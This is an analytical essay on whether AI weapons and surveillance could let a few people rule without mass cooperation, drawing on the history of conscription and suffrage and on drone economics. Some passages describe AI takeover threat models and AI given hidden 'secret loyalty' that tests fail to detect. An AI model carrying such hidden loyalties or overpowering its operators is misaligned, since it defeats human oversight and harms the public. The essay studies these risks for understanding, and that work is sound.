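# AI weapons and surveillance as a route to rule by a few, compared with the risk from autonomous superintelligence

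## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to hold?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten a society even if it does exactly what its operators tell it to do. If machines can do the work of soldiers, police and informers, a small group that commands the machines could rule a country without winning over anybody else. This could happen before any AI becomes dangerous on its own, as it would be in an AI takeover, where an AI system seizes power against the will of the people who run it.

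Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the army to clear the parliament building before the deputies can confirm the result. With human soldiers, the order has to pass from a general to a colonel, then to several company commanders, and then to hundreds of soldiers, who find a crowd outside the building that may include their relatives. Drivers have to bring the trucks, and the next morning clerks have to keep paying salaries for a government that many of them think is illegal. Any of these people can refuse, or they can stall, call in sick and wait to see what other units do. If the president instead has armed drones and ground robots that accept commands from one control room, a loyal officer and a dozen technicians may be enough to carry out the same order. By evening, facial recognition cameras can identify people who stood in the crowd. The operation still needs some people,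 for example to charge the batteries, but far fewer of them are in a position to stop it.

The president is attempting a coup, an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state or its armed forces. It is a self-coup because a sitting leader is behind it. If it succeeded, it would lead to power concentration, meaning a few people gain control over decisions that used to need the cooperation of many.

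The machines in the control-room case may or may not be autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Military writers sort weapons by what a person still does. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person can stop an attack, but it doesn't need their approval. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or stops attacks. These categories do not settle whose orders a weapon serves. A drone that fires only when an operator presses a button is no obstacle to a coup if the president chooses the operator. But requiring approval does change how many people must cooperate. If thousands of drones each need their own operator, the coup again depends on thousands of people who might refuse.

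### The five premises

The argument has five steps, and it needs all of them.

1. Rule by force has needed the cooperation of many people.
2. The power of those people to refuse has restrained rulers.
3. AI weapons and AI surveillance can replace them.
4. A few people can command the replacements, and others cannot match them.
5. This becomes possible before AI can overpower its operators.

Because the argument needs every premise to be true, it is less likely to hold than any single premise. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole argument only about a 33 percent chance.

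Anthropic's January 2026 document on how its Claude models should behave states the first three premises plainly. People who tried to grab power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. That need acted as a natural check, which advanced AI could remove by doing these people's work. The passage explains the mechanism well but gives no cases or figures, so it is not evidence for the historical claims in premises 1 and 2.

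Those two premises are easy to confuse. A ruler may need a hundred thousand soldiers and still have little to fear from them, if each soldier expects the others to obey and expects to be shot if he refuses. Numbers give people leverage only when enough of them can refuse at once. So the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves in its armed forces, is useful but incomplete evidence. A country of 50 million with 500,000 people in uniform has a ratio of 1 percent whether they are citizens who expect a vote in return or frightened conscripts. If soldiers seldom restrained rulers, replacing them with machines removes little restraint.

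Premise 3 is a matter of degree, and economists have a measure for it. The elasticity of substitution is how easily capital can replace labour while output stays the same. Write $K$ for capital (here drones, cameras and computers), $L$ for labour (soldiers, police, clerks), $w$ for the cost of labour and $r$ for the cost of capital. At constant output the elasticity is

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{percentage change in } K/L}{\text{percentage change in } w/r}$$

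If soldiers become 10 percent more expensive relative to machines and an army responds by using 5 percent more machines per soldier, $\sigma$ is 0.5. If it uses 20 percent more, $\sigma$ is 2. If $\sigma$ is 0, every machine needs a crew of fixed size and is useless without it. In the standard textbook model, where $\sigma$ is constant, an army can operate without any people only if $\sigma$ is greater than 1.

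A would-be ruler needs machines to replace only enough people that the ruler can select, pay well and watch those who remain. The harder problem is deciding what "output" means when the product is coercion. Stopping a column of tanks and getting a hostile city to pay its taxes are different outputs, and machines may readily replace people in the first but hardly at all in the second.

Premise 4 contains two claims, one about command and one about rivals. The claim about command depends on singular loyalty, which means that an AI system obeys one person or small group over laws and institutions. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three ways someone could gain such command over military AI. Developers could openly train the systems to obey a head of state instead of the rule of law, which Hadshar calls a flawed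 command structure. Someone could build in a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect. Or an actor with a large lead in hacking could take control of many systems at once.

The claim about rivals is at least as doubtful. A coup with drones looks much less likely to succeed if the navy, the opposition's foreign allies and many civilians have drones too. Hadshar lists reasons why power might stay distributed. AI may prove less capable than its developers expect, and lagging developers may catch up with the leader. Voters, civil society and the media may also defend the power they now have, if they realize in time what is happening. She still thinks the risk is high enough to be very concerning, though her case is mainly about mechanisms, and she says parts of it are speculative.

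A ruling clique with obedient machines would be dangerous whenever it arrived, but the argument needs premise 5 to conclude that it would arrive first. Premise 5 also answers the objection that machines strong enough to hold down a population might be strong enough to ignore the clique. However, greater capability makes premise 3 easier to satisfy and premise 5 harder. Let $R$ be the level of capability at which AI can replace enough soldiers, police and officials, and $T$ the level at which it could overpower its operators. The argument holds if $R$ is lower than $T$, or if operators can keep AI obedient beyond $T$. Neither level has an accepted measure. Hadshar points out that power-seekers would be less willing to attempt a coup with AI that might turn on them, so doubt about obedience may itself hold some people back.

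### What "narrow" means

The common contrast between narrow AI and superintelligence mixes two separate questions, how broad a system's abilities are and whose goals it serves. Narrow AI is built or used for a limited set of tasks, such as guiding a drone or matching faces. Autonomous superintelligence far exceeds people in nearly every skill and acts on goals its operators do not control.

Two examples from Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, help to distinguish the two risks. One is the self-driving car that Google was testing at the time. The car had a detailed model of lanes, traffic signs and cyclists, but no model of the office building where its passenger got out, so the passenger had to supply the destination. Hibbard concluded that such a car could not represent a plan to threaten humanity. A guided drone is similar. Its software doesn't need to represent what a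 parliament is, because the person who sends the drone supplies the political goal. A system too limited to take over anything can therefore still help someone who wants to.

Hibbard's other example is a chess machine that takes apart human infrastructure and human bodies for material to enlarge its circuits. Its goal is extremely narrow, but it would need enormous abilities to do this. A reader would therefore learn almost nothing about the danger from the label "narrow" or "general" unless the writer specified whether it described the machine's goal or its abilities.

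In practice, AI systems with broad abilities also work under human orders. Claude is a general-purpose model that can chat, write software or summarise a legal file, and The Decoder mentions a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The contract shows that a defence ministry is buying work from a system with very wide abilities and expects it to follow instructions, though it does not show which tasks the models perform or that they steer weapons. "Narrow AI" is therefore a poor name for the danger from human rulers, since the AI involved need not be narrow.

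### Three versions of the danger

With breadth and loyalty separated, the danger has three versions.

One case is a ruling group that commands existing drones, cameras and face-matching software. Premise 5 is easy to meet here, since a targeting program has no goals that would turn it against its operators. Premise 3 is the hard one, because it requires present machines to replace the many people whom coercion has needed. Whether they can is a factual question, to be answered by looking at how weapons crews, supply depots and police stations are staffed.

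Another possibility is obedient superhuman AI, which is better than human experts at most work but still follows the orders of a few people. Such AI could plan a seizure of power and then staff the ministries, so premise 3 looks much more likely to hold. The argument then depends mainly on premise 5, because an AI that stopped obeying could use the same abilities itself.

The last possibility is that the AI has its own goals. The operators then lose control along with everyone else, premise 4 fails, and the outcome is an AI takeover.

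Evidence that obedient superhuman AI could let a few people rule is not evidence that today's weapons could. If someone proved that AI which outperforms every expert could run an army, a treasury and a secret police for one man, it would follow that such AI is dangerous in his hands. We could conclude nothing from that proof about a quadcopter that loses its radio link, or a face-matching system that still needs an officer to make the arrest. Evidence about today's weapons is also limited. Footage of a drone destroying a tank shows that a machine has done the work of an anti-tank crew, but not who governs the town afterwards.

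### Where the idea comes from

The distinction matters because the best-known statements of the argument mostly concern AI well beyond today's weapons. Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote his book (first copyright 2014) during a debate over whether international law should ban autonomous weapons. Much of the worry then was that robots would kill the wrong people. He expected robot weapons to become more precise than soldiers, and thought the greater long-run risk was a small group ruling by force "without needing the cooperation of citizen soldiers". He said his confidence about precision depended on AI surpassing the human level.

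He also gave singular loyalty a mathematical form. The AI in his book chooses actions to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and it builds the formula from the values of the people it serves. With some notation removed, the score of an outcome $z$ for a privately owned system is

$$U(z) = \sum_{d} c(d)\, u_d(z), \qquad \sum_{d} c(d) = 1$$

where $u_d(z)$ is how much person $d$ values the outcome and $c(d)$ is the weight the system gives that person. In a company the weights might follow shareholdings. In the extreme case one person has weight 1 and everybody else has weight 0. Hibbard drew a consequence that bears directly on surveillance: such a system would watch the population at large even if nobody told it to, because knowing more about other people helps it to serve its owner, unless the owner happens to value their privacy. Present language models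 contain no explicit sum of this sort, so the formula is better taken as a definition of the extreme case than as a description of any machine.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs. It treats the concentration of power as a form of malicious use, separate from rogue AIs. It argues that persuasion, surveillance and autonomous weapons could together let small groups "lock in" control, perhaps permanently. A regime with these tools could watch and direct a population without enlisting millions of citizens as "willing government functionaries". The regime could also outlast the death of its dictator, a moment when such regimes have often been vulnerable.

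Hendrycks and colleagues make two further points that bear on premise 4. Powerful AI depends on data centres, computing power and large stores of data, which few actors possess. A government might also concentrate control for a respectable reason, if it restricted AI to a trusted minority and extended surveillance to prevent terrorism. However, the passage discusses existing and near-future AI together, so a reader cannot tell from it whether present-day cameras and drones would be enough.

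The debate in 2025 and 2026 focuses more on obedient superhuman AI. The research group Forethought published a report on how small groups could use AI to stage coups. Hadshar's illustrative scenario begins in 2029 with AI that does AI research as well as human scientists, and by 2032 a council of officials and company executives directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" controlled by powerful AI (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the essay looks ahead to AI "better than humans at essentially everything". Writers disagree about which risk should take priority, and 80,000 Hours still ranks AI takeover as the more pressing problem.

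The proposed remedies also tend to assume AI with broad capabilities. Hibbard thought that AI built to act on the values of all people would be unlikely to stage a coup for an elite. Anthropic wants Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic. Such refusal requires a system with broad enough understanding to recognise a power grab. A small drone's guidance program, which has coordinates and an image of the target, could not determine from them that the building is a parliament.

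## Did the need for soldiers give ordinary people political power?

Service in mass wars helped some men get the vote, but rulers' need for soldiers has not always brought political rights. Big armies have fought for absolute kings and dictators, and Britain widened its electorate three times in the nineteenth century without a mass war. The record therefore supports a weaker claim than the one historians and social scientists have long made, that people gain political rights when their rulers need them to fight. If that claim were generally true, it would strongly support premises 1 and 2, since rulers needed many soldiers and soldiers could ask for something in return.

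### Rights in return for effort

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski based his version of the theory on the military participation ratio, the share of people who bear arms. He expected societies with a high ratio to be less unequal than societies that leave fighting to a few specialists, because rulers who depend on the masses have to keep them willing to fight. In a passage that Ticchi and Vindigni quote in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), he wrote that passive resistance by the masses is most dangerous to a ruling group "when the state is fighting for survival".

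The ratio can mislead because it can include foreign troops. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, calculated it for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their highest figure for the seventeenth century is 19 percent, for Sweden in 1632, and the next highest is 5.6 percent. Sweden reached 19 percent by hiring foreigners. According to one historian they cite, more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several key battles late in the Thirty Years War were foreign. A Swedish king did not need to offer those men political rights in Sweden to win their support.

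Andreski's argument also doesn't explain why a ruler would keep a promise to his soldiers after the war is over. The economists Ticchi and Vindigni built a model to answer this. A rich elite governs, and everyone else serves in the army whenever war breaks out. Fighting hard requires an effort $\varepsilon$ from each soldier, which the rulers can observe only imperfectly. If too few soldiers make the effort, the country loses, and everyone gives up a share $\lambda$ of their income to the conqueror forever. The elite can do nothing, promise the soldiers money, or promise them the vote.

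The trouble with money is that the elite has to keep paying it, including in years when no enemy is in sight. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the payments cost the elite 10 a year and that a defeat would cost it 100. Just after a war, the chance of another one within a year might be 20 percent. Breaking the promise then saves 10 and costs 20 on average, because cheated soldiers would not fight. After a long peace the chance may be 2 percent, so breaking the promise saves 10 and costs only 2. Soldiers can see this coming, which makes the promise worth little to them. The vote gets round the problem if the elite hands it over soon after the war, while the first calculation still holds, because from then on the voters set the taxes. The elite keeps its word if

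$$V_{\text{democracy}} \ge V_{\text{broken promise}}$$

where each $V$ is the elite's expected income over all future years, with later years counting for less. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the right-hand side, so soldiers can believe the promise of votes only when defeat would be costly enough.

If fighting hard is a large enough burden on the soldiers, the model has three outcomes, depending on how much the elite would lose in a defeat. When it would lose little, it concedes nothing. When it would lose a moderate amount, it grants the vote. When defeat would be ruinous, even a promise of money becomes believable, and the soldiers get payments without the vote. If fighting hard is only a small burden on the soldiers, the elite never grants the vote, because smaller payments are enough.

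So the model does not imply that bigger armies or greater danger bring more democracy. Rulers in the model can punish shirkers only by stopping their payments, whereas real armies have flogged and shot deserters. A ruler who can frighten soldiers into fighting has less reason to offer them anything.

### Four armies

Athens fits the theory best. Its heavy infantry, the hoplites, bought their own shields and spears, so they came from families with some property. The rowers on its expensive warships, the triremes, needed skill but did not have to buy the ships, and most were middle- or lower-class men. Ticchi and Vindigni cite historians who think Athens extended citizens' rights in the sixth and fifth centuries BC because the infantry and the fleet both needed more men. However, the web essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that only about 10 to 20 percent of the city's residents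 were citizens, and that the others had no real political power.

One reader of that essay objected that armies of interchangeable peasants do not produce democracy. In this reader's view, democracy requires a well-trained class that is rich and organised enough to make demands, and so large that only a vote can establish what it wants. Hoplites fit this description, and skilled rowers fit part of it. If the objection is right, soldiers gain leverage by being hard to replace, and a high participation ratio is only a rough sign that they are.

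The mounted knight of medieval Europe was very hard to replace. Each one needed the revenue of a whole manor and fourteen years of training from childhood, according to *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (2026), an opinion piece by a US Army major in Small Wars Journal. Knights came from the landed aristocracy, which also held political power. Harold James, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, argues that aristocrats could claim this power because they did the fighting, and that their rule lost its legitimacy after they stopped. He may be partly right, but political power also led to military power, because a family had to control a manor before it could equip a knight.

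Knights lost their military advantage long before ordinary people gained political power. English commoners with longbows defeated French knights at Agincourt in 1415. Another reader of the essay noted that bowmen, pikemen and gunpowder had challenged the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, and asked where the democracy was. In Britain, a majority of citizens could not vote for the House of Commons until the reform of 1918, some five centuries after Agincourt.

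The way rulers recruited gunpowder infantry helps explain the delay. A musket was cheap compared with a warhorse and armour, and a commoner could learn to use one quickly. The major who wrote in Small Wars Journal says that rulers therefore had to offer the people rights and a share in politics. But cheap weapons and short training also made each soldier easy to replace. Onorato and colleagues describe recruiters who looked for men so poor that even low army pay might attract them, and armies that controlled these men with extremely severe punishments. Several states hired foreigners, who made up about half of the Dutch army by one estimate. Political power stayed mostly with monarchs, nobles and wealthy townsmen.

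The political scientist Brian Downing has argued that the wars of early modern Europe destroyed parliaments that might have led to democracy. Ticchi and Vindigni reply that those wars used professional armies, so the theory does not apply to them. The reply is fair, but it implies that infantry with guns was not enough to give ordinary people political power.

In 1793, facing invasion, France's revolutionary National Convention decreed the *levée en masse*, a mass levy under which the state could oblige anyone to help defend the country. The rich had few ways to escape it. The soldiers still carried muskets, so the harder problem was feeding and supplying so many men. The Convention also adopted a constitution with universal male suffrage, the trade of votes for military service that the theory describes, but the constitution never took effect.

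The levy was also smaller than its reputation suggests. Onorato and colleagues count 732,474 French soldiers in 1794, about 2.7 percent of the population. The army was twice the size it had been in 1747, but its share of the population was only 60 percent higher because the population had grown. By 1797 that share had fallen to 1.4 percent. Napoleon then dropped the mass levy and returned to an older kind of conscription, in which a man with money could pay someone else to serve for him. In 1812 he had 800,000 soldiers, matching the revolution's peak of 2.7 percent of the population, even though the French had by then lost some of the rights they had won in the 1790s.

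### Railways and the size of armies

Truly mass armies came later, and Onorato and colleagues argue that railways made them possible. An army on foot could carry only limited supplies and had to live off the land around it. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would otherwise have starved. Trains could bring food and ammunition to millions of men, and the telegraph allowed generals to command them. The averages for great powers at war show how late the change came:

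| Century | Average army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

For three centuries, the average share of the population serving in the military (the participation ratio) hardly changed, because populations grew along with armies. It therefore cannot explain much of what happened to political rights before 1900.

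To look for turning points, the researchers compared each country with itself over time, using 443 country-years of war. They found no significant change in army size or in the participation ratio after 1789. After 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, armies were about 2 million men larger on average, and the ratio was 2.1 percentage points higher. When the researchers accounted for the length of each country's railways, most of the increase in army size after 1859 disappeared, but more than half of the increase in the ratio remained. Each extra thousand kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. The link with railways broadly held in a wider sample of 60 countries after 1816.

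The researchers consider whether states built more railways because they wanted big armies. They cite earlier work by Dan Bogart, who found that governments expecting war took over railways and influenced their routes but, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. They also compare the British army with the Royal Navy, which had much less use for trains. Between 1813 and 1917, the number of sailors grew by a little over 150 percent and the number of soldiers by 1,231 percent. The gap is large, though other things also changed over that century.

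This work supports premise 1 by showing that a technology can change how many people a state needs for war. The need later shrank again, as states acquired nuclear and precision weapons and many returned to professional armies. But this work's data count only troops intended for use against foreign enemies, not domestic police. They don't show how many people a ruler needs to control his own country, which matters most for the AI argument.

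Besides large armies, the theory requires that soldiers get something in return for serving. Onorato and colleagues found that countries mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their population when they were democracies, after allowing for wealth, literacy and railways. We would expect this if people with rights are more willing to fight, but it does not show that they gained those rights by fighting.

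### Did conscripts get the vote?

The most direct test comes from Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*. They took countries in which some men still lacked the vote, a total of 1,371 country-years since the Napoleonic Wars, and found 47 occasions on which the vote spread to further social classes. Conscription alone made no significant difference. Conscription combined with war did. The estimated chance of an extension in a given year was:

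- about 1.5 percent without conscription, in war or peace
- 2.3 percent with conscription in peacetime
- 11.9 percent with conscription in wartime

The pattern fits the idea of a bargain, because a state asks much more of a conscript in wartime than in peacetime. As a check, Ingesson and colleagues looked at reforms that gave the vote only to women, whom states in their sample did not conscript on any large scale. Conscription did not make those reforms more likely. The result for men survived several other checks, but 47 events is a small number, and the wartime figure must depend on a small part of them.

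The same researchers found no link between conscription and a full change from authoritarian rule to democracy. A government can let more men vote while a king still appoints the ministers, and only three of the transitions to democracy in their data happened in the same year as an extension of the vote. For example, Ingesson and colleagues count the vote for all men in the German Empire of 1871 as a case in favour of the bargain. But Ticchi and Vindigni call that empire an autocracy in practice until the end of the First World War, because real power lay with a federal council that Prussia controlled, and Prussia's voting system favoured the rich.

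Their result on coups is stronger evidence against premise 2. Democracies with conscript armies were no safer from coups than those with professional armies. Argentina conscripted men for most of the twentieth century and still had coups against elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Conscripts have sometimes refused to join a coup, but they may also support one, and in a well-run army they find it hard to coordinate a refusal. So having many citizens in uniform does not guarantee a check on their commanders.

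Governments can also reward soldiers without giving them votes. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage have argued that governments sharply raised taxes on the rich in the twentieth century to compensate those who fought in the two world wars. Onorato and colleagues note that the mass wars coincided with a steep fall in the share of income going to the richest. This suggests that soldiers had bargaining power, but a dictator can also tax the rich to reward soldiers.

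### Mass armies without democracy

Prussia built a mass army and gave its people social reforms instead of political power. After Napoleon defeated it in 1806, its government abolished serfdom, and a law of 1814 required all male subjects to serve three years on active duty, two in the reserve and fourteen in the militia. Between 1883 and 1889, Bismarck introduced sickness insurance, accident insurance and pensions in the German Empire. The Kaiser promised equal voting rights during the First World War, but democracy did not arrive until 1919, after Germany had lost the war and amid a serious threat of revolution.

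In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, Prussia was open to invasion and defeat would have been ruinous, so its rulers could make believable promises of social reform and keep their power. Britain was an island with less to lose, so its rulers had to offer the vote. This is clever, but they infer the size of the threat, $\lambda$, from geography and have no separate measure of it. The model could fit almost any outcome if we decided afterwards how frightened the elite must have been.

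Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union are harder cases. Both fielded armies of millions, and neither gave its soldiers a free vote. The Soviet Union faced ruin in 1941, so the model can account for it, but Germany had started the war itself. Both regimes also relied on propaganda and terror. A state can evidently need millions of soldiers without those soldiers being able to restrain it.

### Fear of revolt

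Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the spread of the vote by the threat of revolution rather than the need for soldiers. In their theory, the rich could promise the poor money to prevent a revolution, but the poor have no reason to trust the rich to keep that promise once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes future redistribution believable. The wartime model involves the same problem of trust, but with a different threat. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, ordinary people matter because they can rebel, riot or strike, whether or not they have ever served as soldiers.

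The theory that elites extended the vote to avoid revolution explains nineteenth-century Britain better than the need for soldiers does. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without fighting any war comparable to the Napoleonic Wars. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the first reform, reportedly said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution" (quoted in *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel's 2026 literature review on AI and the causes of democracy). But Grey had to persuade a reluctant elite, so he had reason to exaggerate the danger. Other economists explain the reforms by a conflict between landlords and the commercial classes.

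Comparative studies have not separated the effects of revolt and military service very well. Adam Przeworski examined extensions of the vote in many countries and concluded that the threat of revolution was the main cause. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen studied the same threat in Europe between 1820 and 1938. According to Ingesson and colleagues, neither study estimated the effect of conscription. Przeworski looked at whether elites were preparing for war, and Aidt and Jensen only allowed for differences between years. A country could have restless workers and a conscript army at once, as Germany did in 1918, and we could not tell from such results which of the two frightened its rulers more.

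Ingesson and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by timing. If rulers feared armed conscripts, the danger should have been greatest just after a war, when the troops came home, and it should have led to wider democratic reforms. They found no sign of this. The result counts against the idea that rulers feared returning soldiers, but it is weak evidence on whether they feared workers, because a general strike or an urban uprising does not need conscripts.

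The votes that women gained around the First World War make it even harder to separate the political effect of needing soldiers from that of needing workers. Britain's reform of 1918 enfranchised many women over 30, and President Wilson told the US Senate that women's suffrage was essential to winning the war. Few of these women had fought, but the war gave them leverage because it relied on work they could stop doing. American suffragists even threatened to reduce their effort if they did not get the vote.

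### A contributing cause

Von Knebel's review groups the explanations for the rise of democracy under economic development and greater equality, security, and the growing value of educated workers. On the economic account, elites accept democracy more easily when the gap between rich and poor is small and when they can move their capital away from high taxes. On the education account, employers needed skilled workers and so had a reason to accept public schooling. But von Knebel notes that the benefits of schooling would take decades to arrive and that any single factory owner would gain little from them. The review treats the need for large armies as a real cause of democracy's rise, and military automation as a contributing danger to democracy, behind the automation of work in general and rising inequality.

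The review is less convincing on revolt. Von Knebel thinks fear of being overthrown was unlikely to be the driving force, partly because countries with many armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and the rebels still needed NATO aircraft to bring down Qaddafi. But people can threaten a government without guns by striking, or by protesting when the police are unwilling to shoot. The review also concentrates on transitions that rulers began or helped along and sets revolutions aside, so it is a poor basis for concluding that revolt mattered less than military service.

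Mass military service contributed to democracy mainly when a state at war needed willing effort from men who could not yet vote. The contribution could be large. Britain still had only about 8 million voters after its three nineteenth-century reforms, and the act of 1918 raised the number to 21 million. But mass service was not necessary for widening the vote, since those earlier reforms happened without it. Nor was it enough to produce democracy, as Prussia, Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union show.

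Even where military service helped people win the vote, they would not necessarily lose it once the state stopped needing soldiers. The causes that create a democracy can differ from those that sustain it. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, democracy is permanent once the elite has granted it. American history is less reassuring. The Fifteenth Amendment gave African American men the vote after many had fought for the Union in the Civil War, but white politicians then found ways to keep them from using it. One was to hold primary elections open only to whites, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1944, during another war. The right had stayed in the Constitution throughout, but nobody with enough power had been willing to enforce it.

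## What changes when weapons need more capital and fewer people?

A ruler who buys more weapons may need fewer soldiers, none, or as many as before. Premise 3 depends on which is true, because soldiers have no leverage over a ruler who can do without them. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) describes armies as producing security from labour and capital, much as factories produce goods, with technology determining which mix of the two works best.

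### One hundred units of force

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler needs force $F = 100$. Capital $K$ is the number of drones and labour $L$ is the number of people. Three simple formulas give very different armies.

If every drone needs its own pilot, then force is $F = \min(K, L)$, where $K$ is the number of drones and $L$ is the number of pilots. To field a force of 100, the ruler needs 100 pilots, however many drones he buys. If he has 10,000 drones and 100 pilots, 9,900 drones go unused.

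If drones can replace people, but less and less well as people become scarce, the formula might be $F = \sqrt{KL}$. A force of $F = 100$ then requires $L = 10{,}000/K$, so adding drones reduces the number of people needed, but never to zero.

If a drone does everything a person does, then $F = K + L$, and 100 drones are enough with nobody at all.

| Formula | Elasticity of substitution | People needed with 100 drones | With 400 | With 10,000 |
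|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(K, L)$ | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $\sqrt{KL}$ | 1 | 100 | 25 | 1 |
| $K + L$ | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of people needed can fall to zero even if machines are imperfect substitutes for them. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, one possible formula for military force is $F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{K} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{L}\right)^2$, where $K$ is the number of drones and $L$ is the number of people. Under this formula, 400 drones can provide a force of 100 without any people.

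When the elasticity is 1, the last few people are very expensive to replace. Going from 25 people to one takes 25 times as many drones. If a drone costs as much as a person, the cheapest army has 100 of each and costs 200, while the one-person army costs 10,001. A ruler who is afraid of his own troops might still pay part of the difference, or stop at 25 people if he can find that many he trusts.

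The military power of remotely piloted drones is close to $\min(K, L)$, since a drone is useless without a crew. Software that lets drones find and attack targets by themselves changes the formula, because drones without crews become usable. So autonomy matters more to premise 3 than the number of drones does. A fully autonomous drone may still need someone to launch it or choose its mission, so finding out how many people an army needs requires counting them, even if its drones are called autonomous.

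Real armies do not fit any one of these formulas. Gartzke points out that tanks can replace soldiers, but also that tanks and infantry each fight better with the other's help. Armies have long wanted to put machines in the line of fire instead of people, but they have only partly succeeded because combat requires an enormous number of judgements that machines could not make. In civilian work, robots have mostly taken over repetitive, precise tasks, while people have kept many unskilled jobs because their labour costs less than a machine. We should therefore not assume that a checkpoint guard will be easier to replace than a fighter pilot.

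### The labour inside the machines

The formulas include only the people who operate weapons, not those who build and repair them, deliver their fuel and update their software. If every five drones need one mechanic, an army of 100 autonomous drones has no soldiers but still depends on 20 mechanics, who could bring it to a halt.

The war in Ukraine shows that an army can move people away from the trenches and still need them. The military analyst Michael Kofman, whom Noah Smith quotes in *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), reports that very little Ukrainian infantry is now at the front. Casualties have shifted towards drone operators, logistics troops and others in supporting roles.

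How much leverage these people have depends on timing. A worker who built a drone last year cannot take it back when the president uses it against parliament, though a mechanic can still refuse to service it. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 drones and loses 200 a day. They will last 50 days, far longer than most coups. A year-long civil war would consume 73,000 drones at the same rate, so the ruler would need another 63,000, and factory workers could stop the war by going on strike.

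The ruler could also import drones. Smith thinks China may be the only country that has mastered every part of the drone supply chain. A ruler who buys drones from China depends on foreign workers, who may not care what he does at home, but he also gives the Chinese government leverage over him. Gartzke considers a more extreme case, in which machines make the machines. Victory would then hardly depend on labour, and workers would lose most of their leverage in a long war. No drone factory, in Ukraine or elsewhere, is evidence that this has happened.

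### Cheaper than infantry

Smith, an economist and blogger, made a much stronger claim in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, a Quartz article, a version of which appeared on his blog in March 2014 as *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*. He predicted that autonomous drone armies might soon "become cheaper than infantry at any scale". Bombers and tanks could already destroy infantry, but they were so expensive that guerrillas with cheap rifles could outlast a rich country, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. If drones removed the guerrillas' price advantage, a few rich owners, whom Smith called Robot Lords, could do what they liked to everyone else. Smith conceded that people with guns had also put Stalin and Mao in power, but he thought such tyrants still had to win popular support, which the owner of a robot army would not need.

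Smith's prediction that cheap drones will lead to an army without people holds only if drones are also close substitutes for people. Suppose a ruler wants an army of strength $F = 100$, made up of $K$ drones and $L$ people. If $F = K + L$, he buys whichever is cheaper, so a small fall in the price of drones can lead him to replace everyone. If $F = \sqrt{KL}$, the cheapest army has $K/L = w/r$, where $w$ is the cost of a person and $r$ the cost of a drone. When a drone costs a hundredth as much as a person, he buys 1,000 drones and keeps 10 people. If $F = \min(K, L)$, he still needs 100 people, however cheap drones become.

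Smith also gives too little support for his historical claim. Commoners had guns for centuries before most of them had votes, and he says only that the gun, along with the printing press, capitalism and the sailing ship, "might" have liberated people.

By 2025 Smith considered his prediction "utterly vindicated". The war in Ukraine supports a good part of it. Kofman reports that drones cause most daily casualties there, although critics had told Smith that jamming would make drones useless. But Smith also writes that people still pilot the drones. Jamming can cut the radio link, so some drones trail fibre-optic cable, and the supply of skilled operators limits how many can fly at once. Extra drones therefore go unused unless there are more operators. The war has shown that drones can kill infantry very effectively, but not that an army of drones can fight without people or that it costs less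 than infantry at any scale. Smith expects AI to remove the need for pilots, and he may be right. He admits he has no expertise in military technology and cannot predict how drones will fare against cheap lasers.

His explanation for the falling relative cost of machines also applies to some rulers more than others. Soldiers become more expensive as wages rise and as society places a higher value on each life. Wages and the value placed on life are both high in rich democracies. A dictator who cares little about his soldiers' lives has less reason to economize on soldiers. If he bought machines, it would more likely be because he doubted his soldiers' loyalty.

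In the later essay, Smith also takes a quite different view of the politics, arguing that new weapons force whole societies to reorganise. Gunpowder armies needed tax collectors and banks, and the armies of the world wars needed modern corporations and supply systems. In a drone war between large countries, the side whose economy can build more drones might win. A government fighting such a war would need a great many engineers, factory workers and taxpayers, whereas a Robot Lord needs hardly anybody. Both essays can be right, because a ruler can repress an unarmed population with a stock of weapons that would run out within weeks against another great power.

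### Winning a battle and ruling a town

Gartzke separates conquest, which means taking something, from coercion, which means getting people to do something. Conquest can succeed without the victim's agreement, as when a mugger knocks a man out and empties his pockets, but coercion requires it. Gartzke argues that destroying an enemy's machines often fails as coercion because the loser can still refuse to give in. In 1991, bombing wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces but did not make him leave Kuwait. Gartzke therefore expects robot wars to be more frequent and less decisive, with more attacks on civilians, because the other side most fears losing people.

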